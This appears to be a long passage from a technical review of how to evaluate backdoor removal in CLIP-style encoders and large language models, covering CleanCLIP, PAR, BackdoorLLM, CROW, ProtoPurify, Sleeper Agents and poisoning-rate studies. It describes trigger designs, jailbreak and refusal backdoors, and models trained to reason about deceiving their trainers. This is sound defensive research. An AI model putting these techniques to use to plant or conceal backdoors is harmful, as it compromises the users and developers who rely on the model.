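| L_SS only | 13.05% | 0.9% | 11.09% | 0.5% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 18.10% | 10.46% | 18.14% | 9.8% |

These accuracies are low because the model learned from only 3 million pairs. OpenAI trained its public CLIP checkpoint on 400 million pairs. To test this more useful model, Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned it on poisoned data. CleanCLIP then lowered ASR from 94.6% to 17% and accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

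Some patterns from small classifiers reverse here. Plain fine-tuning usually removes BadNets from small classifiers more easily than Blended, but with only 10,000 clean pairs, CleanCLIP left an ASR of 53.00% for BadNets and 5.9% for Blended. Heavier poisoning can also help fine-tuning remove backdoors from small classifiers, but it made purification harder for CleanCLIP. With a stronger L_SS, the ASR after purification rose from 2.38% with 75 poisoned images to 7.7% with 1,500.

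### Equal accuracy, different pretraining

Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, tested whether CleanCLIP also works on models whose pretraining already included a self-supervised loss. They compared models pretrained with the contrastive loss alone to models pretrained with both losses. Several successors to CLIP combine contrastive and self-supervised losses because this can raise accuracy.

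They trained ResNet-50 models on 3 million and 6 million pairs and poisoned 0.05% of each dataset with BadNets. They chose models with similar zero-shot accuracy, and every one had an ASR above 99%. They then ran CleanCLIP for 20 epochs on 100,000 clean pairs, with at least eight learning rates, and kept the most accurate model whose ASR was at most 5%.

On the 6-million-pair dataset, the two models had almost the same accuracy before purification, 23.76% with the contrastive loss and 23.86% with the combined loss. After purification, the contrastive-loss model had an accuracy of 24.04%, and the combined-loss model only 13.05%. Someone who benchmarked only the contrastive-loss model would conclude that CleanCLIP removes the backdoor without reducing accuracy, and a defender could not tell from the starting accuracy or ASR that the combined-loss model would behave differently.

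The same difference appeared in other settings. The table gives the relative change in zero-shot accuracy needed to reach an ASR of 5% or less:

| Backdoored model | Contrastive loss alone | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, ResNet-50, 3 million pairs | +3% | −17% |
| BadNets, ResNet-50, 6 million pairs | +1% | −45% |
| BadNets, vision transformer, 6 million pairs | −30% | −41% |
| BadNets, public CLIP checkpoint poisoned by fine-tuning | −17% | −33% |
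| Label-consistent attack, trained from scratch | +10% | −16% |

The public checkpoint was about 60% accurate after poisoning, so a relative drop of 17% is about 10 percentage points and a drop of 33% is about 20. The contrastive loss alone therefore doesn't guarantee that purification will cause only a small drop in accuracy. The vision transformer also lost nearly a third of its accuracy under that objective, so architecture matters too.

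Verma and colleagues tried stronger versions of fine-tuning on the models with combined pretraining. They doubled the clean set, trained for up to 100 epochs and gave the self-supervised loss more weight. These changes slightly improved the trade-off curve but never removed the backdoor without a large loss of accuracy. Heavy regularization also failed, as did shrinking the weights and adding noise before fine-tuning.

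With contrastive pretraining, accuracy stayed high and ASR stayed low as fine-tuning continued, so a defender could use the last model. With combined pretraining, the best model came partway through fine-tuning, and training further could lower accuracy and raise ASR again. A defender without the trigger could not find that point. The table's accuracies come from models selected by true ASR, so they are better than a defender could expect.

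The gap widened when five poisoned examples remained among the 100,000 supposedly clean pairs. The model with contrastive pretraining kept its accuracy at an ASR of about 30% to 50%, while the model with combined pretraining on 6 million pairs reached an ASR of 5% only after losing about 80% of its accuracy.

Verma and colleagues conclude that the combined loss plants the backdoor more firmly. They also tested whether purification fails when it repeats the pretraining objective, by adding a third loss based on clusters of similar images. This didn't help, but the new objective still contained both of the old losses, so the test doesn't rule out that explanation. The two groups of models also differed in batch size, with 256 pairs for the contrastive loss and 128 for the combined one. There is strong evidence that CleanCLIP can succeed on one model and fail on another of equal accuracy, but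 weaker evidence for why.

The combined loss does not strengthen every attack, either. When Bansal and colleagues pretrained with it, the label-consistent attack had an ASR of 0.01%, compared with 83.58% under the contrastive loss. Verma and colleagues advise practitioners to pretrain with the contrastive loss alone so that they can purify the model later. Someone who downloads a checkpoint can't follow this advice but can build practice models with the same pretraining objective as the suspect checkpoint.

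### Perturb and Recover

CLIP experiments usually use random noise for the BadNets and Blended triggers. Singh and colleagues also tried stripes, faint triangles and the word "Watermarked", and found that CleanCLIP was much less effective against these triggers on ResNet-50. One possible reason is that CleanCLIP's image alterations happen to resemble noise.

Adding stripes to CleanCLIP's image alterations confirmed the explanation. ASR for a Blended trigger made of stripes fell from 61.8% to 0.1%, but for the text trigger it fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%. CleanCLIP evidently relied on alterations that resembled the trigger, and a defender can't choose those in advance.

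Their own method, Perturb and Recover (PAR), pushes the embeddings of clean images and captions away from those of the backdoored model. For images, it measures the average squared distance

S_image = (1/N) Σ ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖²,

where φ(x) is the current embedding of image x and φ₀(x) is the backdoored model's embedding. S_text is the same for captions. PAR then minimises

L_CLIP − ½ (S_image + S_text),

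but drops either distance from the loss once it exceeds a threshold. After that, training mainly restores the match between images and captions, although the distance term returns if the embeddings drift back.

All embeddings have length 1, so S equals 2 minus twice the average cosine similarity and can't exceed 4. The researchers set the threshold to 2.15, at which the average cosine similarity is about −0.08, so the new embeddings are roughly at right angles to the old ones. Any system that stores embeddings from the original model would have to recompute them, and a chatbot trained on the old embeddings would probably need retraining.

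A large distance doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone. If a model reversed the sign of every image and text embedding, S would reach its maximum of 4, but every image-caption similarity would stay the same, and so would L_CLIP, zero-shot accuracy and ASR. For PAR to work, training must therefore find a different solution, and only experiments can show whether it does.

Singh and colleagues poisoned public CLIP checkpoints with 2,000 triggered images among about 400,000 and purified them with 250,000 clean pairs. They chose PAR's threshold so that PAR roughly matched CleanCLIP's accuracy on one attack, the striped patch on ResNet-50, and used the same threshold for the other attacks. The table shows zero-shot ASR on ImageNet after purification. The BadCLIP attack optimises its trigger using the model itself.

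| Trigger | ResNet-50: CleanCLIP | ResNet-50: PAR | ViT-B/32: CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32: PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, noise patch | 14.5% | 6.3% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| BadNets, striped patch | 62.3% | 42.4% | 86.8% | 50.1% |
| Blended, noise | 19.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Blended, stripes | 61.8% | 0.1% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Blended, triangles | 48.7% | 10.3% | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| Blended, text | 42.4% | 18.1% | 62.9% | 37.3% |
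| BadCLIP | 40.1% | 30.4% | 19.6% | 18.2% |

Both methods lowered accuracy from about 58% to 53% on ResNet-50 and from about 59% to 55% on ViT-B/32. PAR left a lower ASR in every row, but on ViT-B/32 the striped patch still worked on about half of the images. A higher threshold can reduce ASR further but also lowers accuracy somewhat. PAR also adds noise to its training images, which may partly explain why it did so well against noise triggers.

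CleanCLIP's results depend heavily on its settings. The BadCLIP paper reported an ASR of 89.6% and an accuracy of 54.0% after CleanCLIP. Singh and colleagues found settings that lowered ASR to 40.1% at almost the same accuracy. Anyone who compared a new method with the earlier ASR would have overstated its advantage over CleanCLIP by about 50 points.

Singh and colleagues planted most of these backdoors with CLIP's ordinary contrastive loss, so the comparison doesn't show whether PAR also works on models with combined pretraining.

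### Prompt tuning and encoders trained on images alone

*Neural Antidote* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tunes text prompts for each class instead of fine-tuning the whole model. It reports an average accuracy of 58.86% and an ASR of 0.39% over seven attacks. Prompt tuning normally leaves the encoders frozen, so anyone who uses the image encoder without the new prompts may still get the backdoor. Evaluators should therefore test such a method with retrieval or a linear classifier as well as with the tuned prompts.

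*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) works on prompt-tuned CLIP models. It reconstructs a possible trigger for each class, picks the most suspicious one, adds it to clean labelled images and retrains the model to give the correct labels. This brought ASR below 10%. The method needs a class list, so it suits a finished classifier better than an encoder whose future uses are unknown.

The figures for all three newer methods come from their inventors. CleanCLIP is the only purifier here that other teams have retested. Two teams did so, and both found failures that did not appear in its original experiments.

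Self-supervised image encoders, which learn from images without captions or labels, need yet another test. *BadEncoder* (2021) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in such an encoder, and in CLIP's image encoder, before anyone trains a downstream classifier. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) gives the general form of these attacks. The attacker minimises

1 − similarity(f\*(triggered input), f(target)),

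where f is the original encoder and f\* the backdoored one, and adds a second term that keeps clean embeddings close to their original values. The target can be an example of any class. A classifier trained on the embeddings will then tend to assign triggered images to that class, provided its task includes it.

A downstream task without the target class can therefore make a backdoored encoder look safe. The evaluator should include a task with that class, and should also measure how similar the embeddings of triggered images are to the target's embedding and compare the result with a clean encoder's. *BadEncoder* reports that the backdoor detector MNTD and the certified defense PatchGuard were inadequate, but neither purifies the encoder.

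CleanCLIP's self-supervised image loss needs no captions, so it could in principle run on these encoders. But Verma and colleagues found that this loss worked poorly on models already pretrained with it, which gives some reason for caution.

### Loss of general ability

The clean set is usually tiny compared with the pretraining data. The PAR experiments use 250,000 clean pairs, about 0.06% as many as the 400 million used to train the original CLIP, and all of them come from a single dataset. The encoder may have learned to recognize thousands of subjects that hardly appear in these pairs, and the purification loss does little to preserve that ability.

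The source of the image-text pairs used for purification can affect accuracy even on a standard test. When Bansal and colleagues purified models pretrained on 3 million pairs, using captions from COCO instead of the pretraining dataset reduced average ImageNet accuracy from 18.88% to 15.09%. They call this decline minor, but it is a relative drop of 20%.

Two scores can also move in opposite directions. Singh and colleagues used real or synthetic images to purify a ViT-B/32 model that had a striped-patch backdoor. Retrieval accuracy is the share of COCO images for which the model ranks a correct caption in its top five.

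| Clean data for PAR | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ASR | COCO retrieval accuracy | COCO ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 real pairs | 54.4% | 50.1% | 69.5% | 53.5% |
| 250,000 synthetic pairs | 50.0% | 15.9% | 71.0% | 22.6% |
| 500,000 synthetic pairs | 48.0% | 3.7% | 69.4% | 8.8% |

Synthetic data lowered ASR without hurting retrieval, but ImageNet accuracy was as much as 6.4 points lower than with real data, a loss that testing only retrieval would miss. The researchers suggest that the synthetic images differ too much from the pretraining data, while their captions may be better.

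Supervised fine-tuning carries a greater risk of this kind. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, it removed the backdoor and raised ImageNet accuracy from about 19% to 41%, but the first figure is zero-shot and the second was measured after training on ImageNet labels. So the rise does not show whether the encoder can still match images with captions or recognise anything outside ImageNet.

Several tests together can reveal what an encoder has lost:

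| Test before and after purification | Loss it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification on several datasets unlike the clean pairs | Subjects that the clean pairs did not cover |
| Retrieval in both directions, from image to caption and back | Poorer matching of detailed descriptions |
| Pairs of captions that differ only in a colour or in left and right | Damage from altered training images whose captions no longer fit |
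| Linear classifiers on frozen embeddings | Visual information that the image encoder no longer provides |
| Sketches and other unusual versions of ImageNet classes | Weaker performance on unfamiliar kinds of image |

The third test follows from Singh and colleagues' objection that strong image alterations can make captions wrong. Flipping a picture makes a caption wrong if it says one object is left of another, and changing the picture's colours can do the same to a caption that names them.

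Comparing zero-shot and linear results helps locate the damage. If zero-shot accuracy falls but linear accuracy stays level, the image encoder's embeddings still contain the information needed to classify images but no longer match the text encoder's. Such a model might still suit a team training its own photo classifier, but it would work badly for searching photographs by description.

If the encoder is part of a system that generates text, the evaluator should also test that system, for example by checking the quality of its captions.

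These tests need no trigger, so a defender can run them on the suspect checkpoint. As with classifiers, a benchmark needs a control without a backdoor. For CLIP, the original public checkpoint can serve as the control.

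## Why results change on large language models

A generative language model has no fixed classes, and most of its inputs have no single correct answer. To measure ASR, evaluators have to define the behaviour the attacker wants, such as "the model refuses a harmless request" or "the program contains a security hole", and decide how to recognise it in generated text. Clean accuracy has no direct equivalent, so they use a set of ability and safety tests instead.

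### Attack success in generated text

A simple rule is enough to score some backdoor behaviours. If a backdoor makes the model insert a fixed line into every program, a text search will find that line. Harmful answers are harder to score, so evaluators often use a second language model as a judge.

The following figures are invented. A jailbreak backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests that it should refuse. An evaluator sends 100 such requests with the trigger, before and after purification:

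| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Complete harmful answer | 70 | 20 |
| Agreement without usable content | 15 | 10 |
| Incoherent text | 0 | 45 |
| Refusal | 15 | 25 |

Purification lowers ASR only from 85% to 75% if every response without a refusal phrase counts as a success, but from 70% to 20% if a judge counts only complete harmful answers. It looks far more effective under the second rule, although much of that drop comes from damage to the model's ability to write.

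The evaluator must also send the same requests without the trigger. If the purified model still gives 18 complete harmful answers, the trigger adds only 2 points, and the remaining problem is mostly weak safety training. If it gives none, the backdoor accounts for all 20 harmful answers.

In the benchmark *BackdoorLLM*, the measured success of the BadChain attack depends on the scoring rule. The attack makes a model add a false last step to a maths solution, multiplying the correct answer by 2.1. The looser score counts every response that contains this step, while the stricter one counts only those that reach the exact target number. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, the attack scored 82.5% on the looser measure and 8.6% on the stricter one against Llama-2-7B, compared with 99.2% and 84.4% against Llama-3-70B. Llama-2-7B solved only 21.2% of the problems without an attack, so it rarely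 had a correct answer to multiply. The stricter score therefore makes large models look much more vulnerable than small ones, partly because they are better at maths.

The benchmark also reports how often models complied with harmful requests with and without a trigger. The figures for backdoored models are averages over five attacks:

| Model | Original model, no trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger | Effect of the trigger |
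|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21.1% | 34.0% | 84.2% | 50.3 points |
| Llama-2-13B | 10.5% | 10.3% | 89.8% | 79.5 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.1% | 36.0% | 84.2% | 48.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | 84.5% | 57.6% | 88.9% | 31.2 points |

ASR with the trigger is similar for all four models, but the trigger's effect ranges from 31 to 80 points. Even without a backdoor, the original Mistral model complied with 84.5% of the requests, so an ASR of 84% after purification would give almost no evidence about whether the backdoor survived. The attacker's training made Mistral more cautious when the trigger was absent, probably because the training data paired untriggered harmful requests with safe answers.

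The original Llama-2 figures, with and without the trigger, are all multiples of 1/19. This suggests that the test used very few prompts, so small differences from these baselines mean little.

Evaluators should report how often a model complies with harmful requests with and without the trigger, before and after purification, and the same two rates for a model that never had a backdoor. The difference between the two rates isn't enough by itself, because a purified model that complies with every harmful request shows no trigger effect and is still unsafe.

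### What replaces clean accuracy

In its defense comparison, *BackdoorLLM* uses perplexity to measure general quality. For a text of T tokens (words or parts of words), perplexity is

exp[ −(1/T) Σ log P(xₜ | earlier tokens) ],

where P is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A lower value means better prediction. But a model can predict text well and still ignore instructions or refuse harmless requests.

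*CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024, not the team behind FST), which introduces a purifier of the same name, uses MT-Bench instead. MT-Bench is a set of open-ended questions, and here the language model GPT-4o-mini scores the answers from 0 to 10. This comes closer to measuring what users care about, but the scores depend on the judging model, and one average can hide the loss of a particular skill. The main comparison uses MT-Bench even for models that write code, although it doesn't test whether their programs run correctly.

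A reasonable set of tests would include open-ended questions, knowledge and maths questions with fixed answers, and coding tasks checked by running the model's code. It also needs harmful requests that the model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. Without these requests, the utility score might not change even if a purifier weakened the model's safety training or made it refuse too much.

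### BackdoorLLM's attacks and defenses

*BackdoorLLM* reports more than 200 experiments with eight attacks. Five of them poison the data used for fine-tuning, and differ mainly in the trigger:

| Attack | Trigger |
|---|---|
| BadNets | The word "BadMagic" at a random place in the prompt |
| VPI | "Discussing OpenAI" at the start |
| Sleeper | "Current year: 2024" at the start |
| MTBA | One of these three, chosen at random for each example |
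| CTBA | All three in the same prompt |

The sixth attack, BadEdit, changes the weights directly. The other two, TA² and BadChain, act mainly while the model is in use. TA² adds a vector to the model's internal activations. BadChain puts corrupted worked examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so purifying the checkpoint cannot remove it.

The defense experiments are much narrower. They cover only the five data-poisoning attacks, one model (Llama-2-7B-Chat) and two behaviours, jailbreaking and refusing harmless requests. One of the seven defenses only tries to detect triggered prompts. The other six left these average ASRs:

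| Defense | Changes the weights | Refusal: ASR | Refusal: perplexity | Jailbreaking: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.1% | 7.66 | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 38.0% | 7.66 | 83.8% |
| Pruning | Yes | 27.2% | 11.93 | 85.7% |
| 4-bit quantization | Yes | 81.5% | 7.56 | 83.0% |
| CROW | Yes | 4.7% | 7.66 | 85.6% |
| Temperature search | No | 18.1% | 7.66 | 83.6% |
| CleanGen | No | 0.1% | 7.66 | 42.2% |

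Fine-tuning used 100 clean instructions for three epochs. Pruning removed the half of the weights that had the least influence when the model processed a sample of Wikipedia text. Quantization stores the weights with less precision. CleanGen works during generation, so it is not a purification method. It replaces tokens to which the suspect model assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does.

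The undefended jailbreak figure above differs from the 96.14% average in the paper's defense comparison. The five values behind that average belong to another task, sentiment misclassification. The jailbreak models averaged 84.24%. Against that baseline, fine-tuning lowers ASR by less than half a point, rather than the 12 points suggested by the 96.14% figure. The correct baseline also explains why the paper describes some defenses as raising ASR. For the Sleeper trigger, CROW raised it from 82.83% to 89.11%.

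No method that changes the weights had a useful effect on jailbreaking. The paper suggests two reasons. A refusal backdoor always produces roughly the same sentence, which training can overwrite, whereas harmful answers vary. Fine-tuning may also weaken the model's ordinary safety training. The published results can't separate these explanations because the defense comparison doesn't report rates without the trigger after purification.

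The temperature result shows a weakness of perplexity. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and the search chose 3.0 for the refusal task. At that setting, a model often picks very unlikely tokens, so the refusal sentence may have disappeared only because the text became incoherent. Perplexity stayed at 7.66 because it depends on the weights, which did not change.

### CROW

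CROW starts from an observation about the hidden states, the lists of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer. In a clean model, they change gradually. In a backdoored Llama-2-7B model, triggered text disturbed them in the early and middle layers. CROW therefore trains the model to keep neighbouring layers similar. If Hₜ⁽ˡ⁾ is the hidden state of token t after layer l, the inconsistency of that layer is

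(1/T) Σ [1 − cos(Hₜ⁽ˡ⁾, Hₜ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)].

As a substitute for the trigger, CROW shifts the input embeddings of each clean text slightly in the direction that most increases the average inconsistency over the layers. It then trains the model to lower

L_LM + α L_cons,

where L_LM is the ordinary prediction loss on the clean text and L_cons is the inconsistency on the shifted version. The experiments used 100 clean instructions and took less than four minutes per model.

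Min, Pham and colleagues argue that a trigger's effect can't grow from layer to layer if each layer changes its input only slightly. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because a layer can leave the hidden states of 100 training texts almost unchanged and still respond strongly to a trigger that wasn't in those texts.

These are averages over the same five triggers. Steering means giving biased answers, and the last three columns are MT-Bench scores:

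| Model and behaviour | ASR: none | ASR: fine-tuning | ASR: CROW | Score: none | Score: fine-tuning | Score: CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, steering | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% | 2.51 | 5.27 | 3.77 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 84.1% | 66.4% | 4.7% | 4.39 | 4.61 | 4.19 |
| Llama-2-13B, steering | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% | 2.65 | 5.48 | 4.59 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% | 4.99 | 4.79 | 4.56 |
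| Mistral-7B, steering | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% | 3.41 | 5.30 | 3.93 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% | 5.18 | 5.11 | 4.54 |

CROW left a much lower ASR than fine-tuning in every row, but also a lower MT-Bench score. The paper emphasises that CROW's scores are close to or above those of the undefended models, but this is a weak standard for the steering models, since ordinary fine-tuning raised their scores by about 2 to 3 points. Some steering attacks were also weak from the start. The Sleeper trigger worked on only 5% of prompts for Llama-2-7B, so removing it is weak evidence that the defence works.

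The paper describes ASR after CROW as consistently below 5%, but 4 of the 30 results are higher. The highest is 25%, for the CTBA refusal backdoor on Llama-2-13B. For BadNets refusal on Llama-2-7B, ASR was 19.63% at the original α, and raising α by 1 brought it below 3%. A defender without the trigger would not have known to make this change. A higher α also lowers quality somewhat. On CodeLlama-7B, raising α from 5.5 to 11 lowered ASR from 0.87% to about zero but also lowered the MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.23.

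*BackdoorLLM* and the CROW paper both tested the refusal backdoors on Llama-2-7B, and their undefended ASR is the same for each trigger. The results after defense are very different:

| Defense | ASR in *BackdoorLLM* | ASR in *CROW* |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 66.4% |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 63.4% |
| 4-bit quantization | 81.5% | 39.5% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Different training settings could explain the gap for fine-tuning, and the two papers prune in different ways. Quantization doesn't train on clean examples, so its 42-point gap must come from something else, perhaps the quantization procedure, the way the model generated text or the scoring rule. The ranking of fine-tuning and quantization also reverses between the papers, with a clear margin in each. The papers share two authors, so their agreement on CROW isn't independent confirmation.

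### ProtoPurify

ProtoPurify, which *Plato's Form* introduced in February 2026, relies on examples of other backdoors. The paper found that different attacks change a model's weights in partly similar directions, and the method tries to remove this shared part:

1. The defender fine-tunes the base model twice on the same dataset, once with a simulated backdoor and once without. The difference between the two sets of weights is a backdoor vector.
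2. The defender repeats this with other attacks and datasets, then averages the vectors for each dataset into a prototype.
3. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and selects the prototype most similar to the result.
4. It compares the two layer by layer, finds where their similarity rises sharply, and leaves the layers below that point alone.
5. In each remaining weight matrix, it splits the suspect update into separate components and shrinks those that match the prototype.

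If W_base is a matrix in the base model, the purified matrix is

W\* = W_base + Σ λᵢ\* aᵢbᵢᵀ.

Each aᵢbᵢᵀ is one component of the update, with original strength λᵢ. If a component matches the prototype, its strength becomes (1 − α)λᵢ. The other components keep their original strengths. Values of α between 0.9 and 1 worked well, but higher values soon destroyed the model's accuracy.

The defender therefore needs the original base weights and many pairs of models fine-tuned from the same base. The clean model in each pair is essential. In the paper, prototypes built from the backdoored models alone lowered accuracy on the Emotion dataset to between 0% and 24%. Once the prototypes exist, purifying a model takes five to ten minutes, not counting the time needed to train all the pairs.

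The main tests used Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on five classification datasets, with four attacks. Across the 20 combinations of dataset and attack, ASR after purification averaged 10.1% on Llama-3-8B and 14.3% on Mistral-7B. According to the abstract, ASR falls below 10% and clean accuracy drops by less than 3%. However, ASR is above 10% in 24 of the 40 individual results, with a maximum of 33.1%, and the largest loss of clean accuracy is 9.6 percentage points.

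On a chatbot dataset, all six results were 9% or lower, even though the prototypes came from classification tasks. These results are encouraging evidence of transfer, since two of the three chatbot attacks were not among the four in the main tests. The main tests excluded prototypes built from the evaluation dataset, but the rest apparently still included the same kinds of attack.

CROW did far worse here than in its own paper, with an average ASR of 35.5% on Llama-3-8B and 45.0% on Mistral-7B. This shows that the earlier results don't carry over to every setting, but it doesn't contradict them, because the tasks and some of the attacks were different.

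ProtoPurify lowered accuracy by about two points on the two clean models described earlier, a drop the paper calls negligible. The paper also tested an attacker who knows the method and strengthens the components it will shrink. When the attacker strengthened them by 20%, ASR after purification averaged 8.6% on Emotion and 11.1% on SST-2. Strengthening them further damaged the model. An attacker could instead train the backdoor to point away from known backdoor vectors, which would attack the method's main assumption more directly.

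### Sleeper Agents and later tests of its trigger

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known experiment on removing backdoors from language models. Researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. They then tested whether ordinary safety training would remove the behaviour.

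The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, the researchers looked for prompts that produced the unsafe behaviour and trained the model to behave well on them. This could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved better on prompts without the trigger but kept the backdoor. After safety training, a low rate of unsafe behaviour on prompts without the trigger is therefore no evidence that a backdoor is gone.

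The backdoor was most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. It persisted even when the final models no longer wrote out such reasoning. The experiment tested standard safety training rather than methods designed to remove backdoors, so its results cannot be used to rank purifiers.

*BackdoorLLM* and the CROW paper both include an attack called Sleeper, but neither replicates the original study. Both borrow the year 2024 as a trigger and plant it with a few hundred poisoned examples. Fine-tuning on 100 clean instructions then lowered ASR for refusal on Llama-2-7B from 54.9% to 8.5% in one paper and to 20.4% in the other. These results show that a short trigger phrase can be fairly easy to remove from a small model. Neither paper tested models trained on deceptive reasoning, so the results don't contradict the finding about those models.

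The results also show no consistent effect of model size. In the CROW paper, the attack success rate of the Sleeper refusal backdoor after fine-tuning was 52.8% on Llama-2-13B and 20.4% on the 7B model. The order reversed for VPI, with 1.1% on the 13B model and 76.8% on the 7B model.

### Counting poisoned documents instead of percentages

Image benchmarks usually describe the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that for language models, the number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, giving larger models more data. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

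If 250 documents are enough for both the smallest and the largest dataset, the poisoning rate needed on the largest is about 43 times lower. A benchmark that kept the rate constant and used 250 poisoned documents on the smallest dataset would need more than 10,800 on the largest. Any difference in how well purification worked could then come from the larger model or from the larger number of poisoned documents.

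A better design keeps the number of poisoned documents fixed while the model and dataset grow, and varies that number separately. The evaluator should also report how many tokens the documents contain and how often training repeats them. The numbers tested have to start low enough to find where the attack begins to fail. In a *BackdoorLLM* test of jailbreaking, 100 poisoned examples already gave BadNets an ASR of 82.7%, and 400 raised it only to 87.9%, so that range is too high.

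The pretraining experiments used simple backdoors, such as producing gibberish after a trigger phrase, and models with at most 13 billion parameters. More complex behaviours or larger models might need a different number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues measured how much poison it takes to plant a backdoor, so we cannot infer from their results whether backdoors planted with equal numbers of documents are equally hard to remove.

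### Which causes the experiments separate

Purification may fail on language models because the defender trains so little. In *BackdoorLLM*'s jailbreak experiments, the attacker trained on 800 examples for five epochs (4,000 example passes), while the defender fine-tuned on 100 examples for three epochs (300 passes) at half the learning rate. The failure of this short fine-tuning doesn't show that longer fine-tuning would also fail.

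But more training is not always enough. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) studied a search system in which a language model uses documents to answer questions. The backdoor was in the retriever, the smaller model that finds the documents. They fine-tuned the retriever on 27,500 clean examples for 5 to 30 epochs, with and without first pruning 30% of its weights. They measured answer quality with F1, a score for the overlap between an answer and the correct one.

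On the HotpotQA question set, the trigger lowered F1 by 28.4 points before purification and by 28.6 to 30.1 points afterwards. On TriviaQA, it lowered F1 by 25.6 points before and 23.1 to 24.1 points afterwards. These results cover only one retriever and one trigger word, so an evaluator still needs to run a similar sweep on a generative model, varying the number of clean examples and the number of updates separately.

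**Adapter-only training.** *BackdoorLLM*'s data-poisoning attacks and all the attacks in the CROW paper use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged. CROW's purification training also uses LoRA. A backdoor planted with LoRA might be easier to remove than one that full training has spread through all the weights. An evaluator can test this by planting the same backdoor once with LoRA and once with full training, then purifying each model with both methods.

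An evaluator could separate the effect of varied outputs from that of weakened safety training by planting a backdoor that makes the model answer harmless questions in French. These answers vary as much as ordinary ones but don't conflict with safety training. If purification removes this backdoor but not one that jailbreaks the model, varied output is probably not the main obstacle to purification.

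**Unknown training data.** The CROW experiments used clean instructions from Stanford Alpaca, the same public dataset that the attacker had poisoned. A real defender often can't match the training data this closely. Rerunning the purifier with instructions from another source would show how much it depends on this match.

An attacker may also plant the backdoor at an earlier stage of training. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists pretraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback among the possible stages. Nearly all the purification experiments above concern poisoned fine-tuning, so they don't test most of these cases.

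CleanGen and ProtoPurify both need a second model that the defender can trust. This requirement is realistic if someone has fine-tuned a well-known public model and the original is still available. But if an attacker poisoned the pretraining data, the base model already contains the backdoor. ProtoPurify only shrinks the changes that fine-tuning made to the base model, so even removing all of them would leave that backdoor in place. Testing these methods with a backdoored base model would show how much their success depends on a clean one.

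None of these comparisons replaces a recovery test, since the CROW and ProtoPurify results above measure ASR only with the purified weights fixed.

### The sizes of the tested models

The experiments on planting backdoors cover a much wider range of models than those on removing them:

| Experiments | Model sizes |
|---|---|
| *BackdoorLLM*, attacks | 1.1 to 70 billion parameters |
| Souly and colleagues, attacks | 0.6 to 13 billion |
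| *BackdoorLLM*, defenses | 7 billion |
| CROW | 7 to 13 billion |
| ProtoPurify | 7 to 8 billion |

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, about 31 times as many as the largest model in these purification experiments. Developers of the strongest current models generally don't publish parameter counts, so the exact difference in size is unknown, but the difference in ability is certainly large. Most of the purification tests also involve short, single answers rather than long reasoning or tool use.

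Existing results don't support a simple correction for model size. In *BackdoorLLM*, BadEdit worked on almost every triggered SST-2 review with GPT-2 but on only 61% to 71% with Llama-3-8B, while BadChain generally became more effective as models got better at reasoning. In the CROW paper, fine-tuning left 31% of the original steering ASR on Llama-2-7B and 53% on the 13B model. For refusal, it left 79% on the 7B model and 70% on the 13B model. Anyone purifying a model with hundreds of billions of parameters should repeat the test on at least two smaller models from the same family, with the same number of poisoned examples, before relying on a result from a 7-billion-parameter model.
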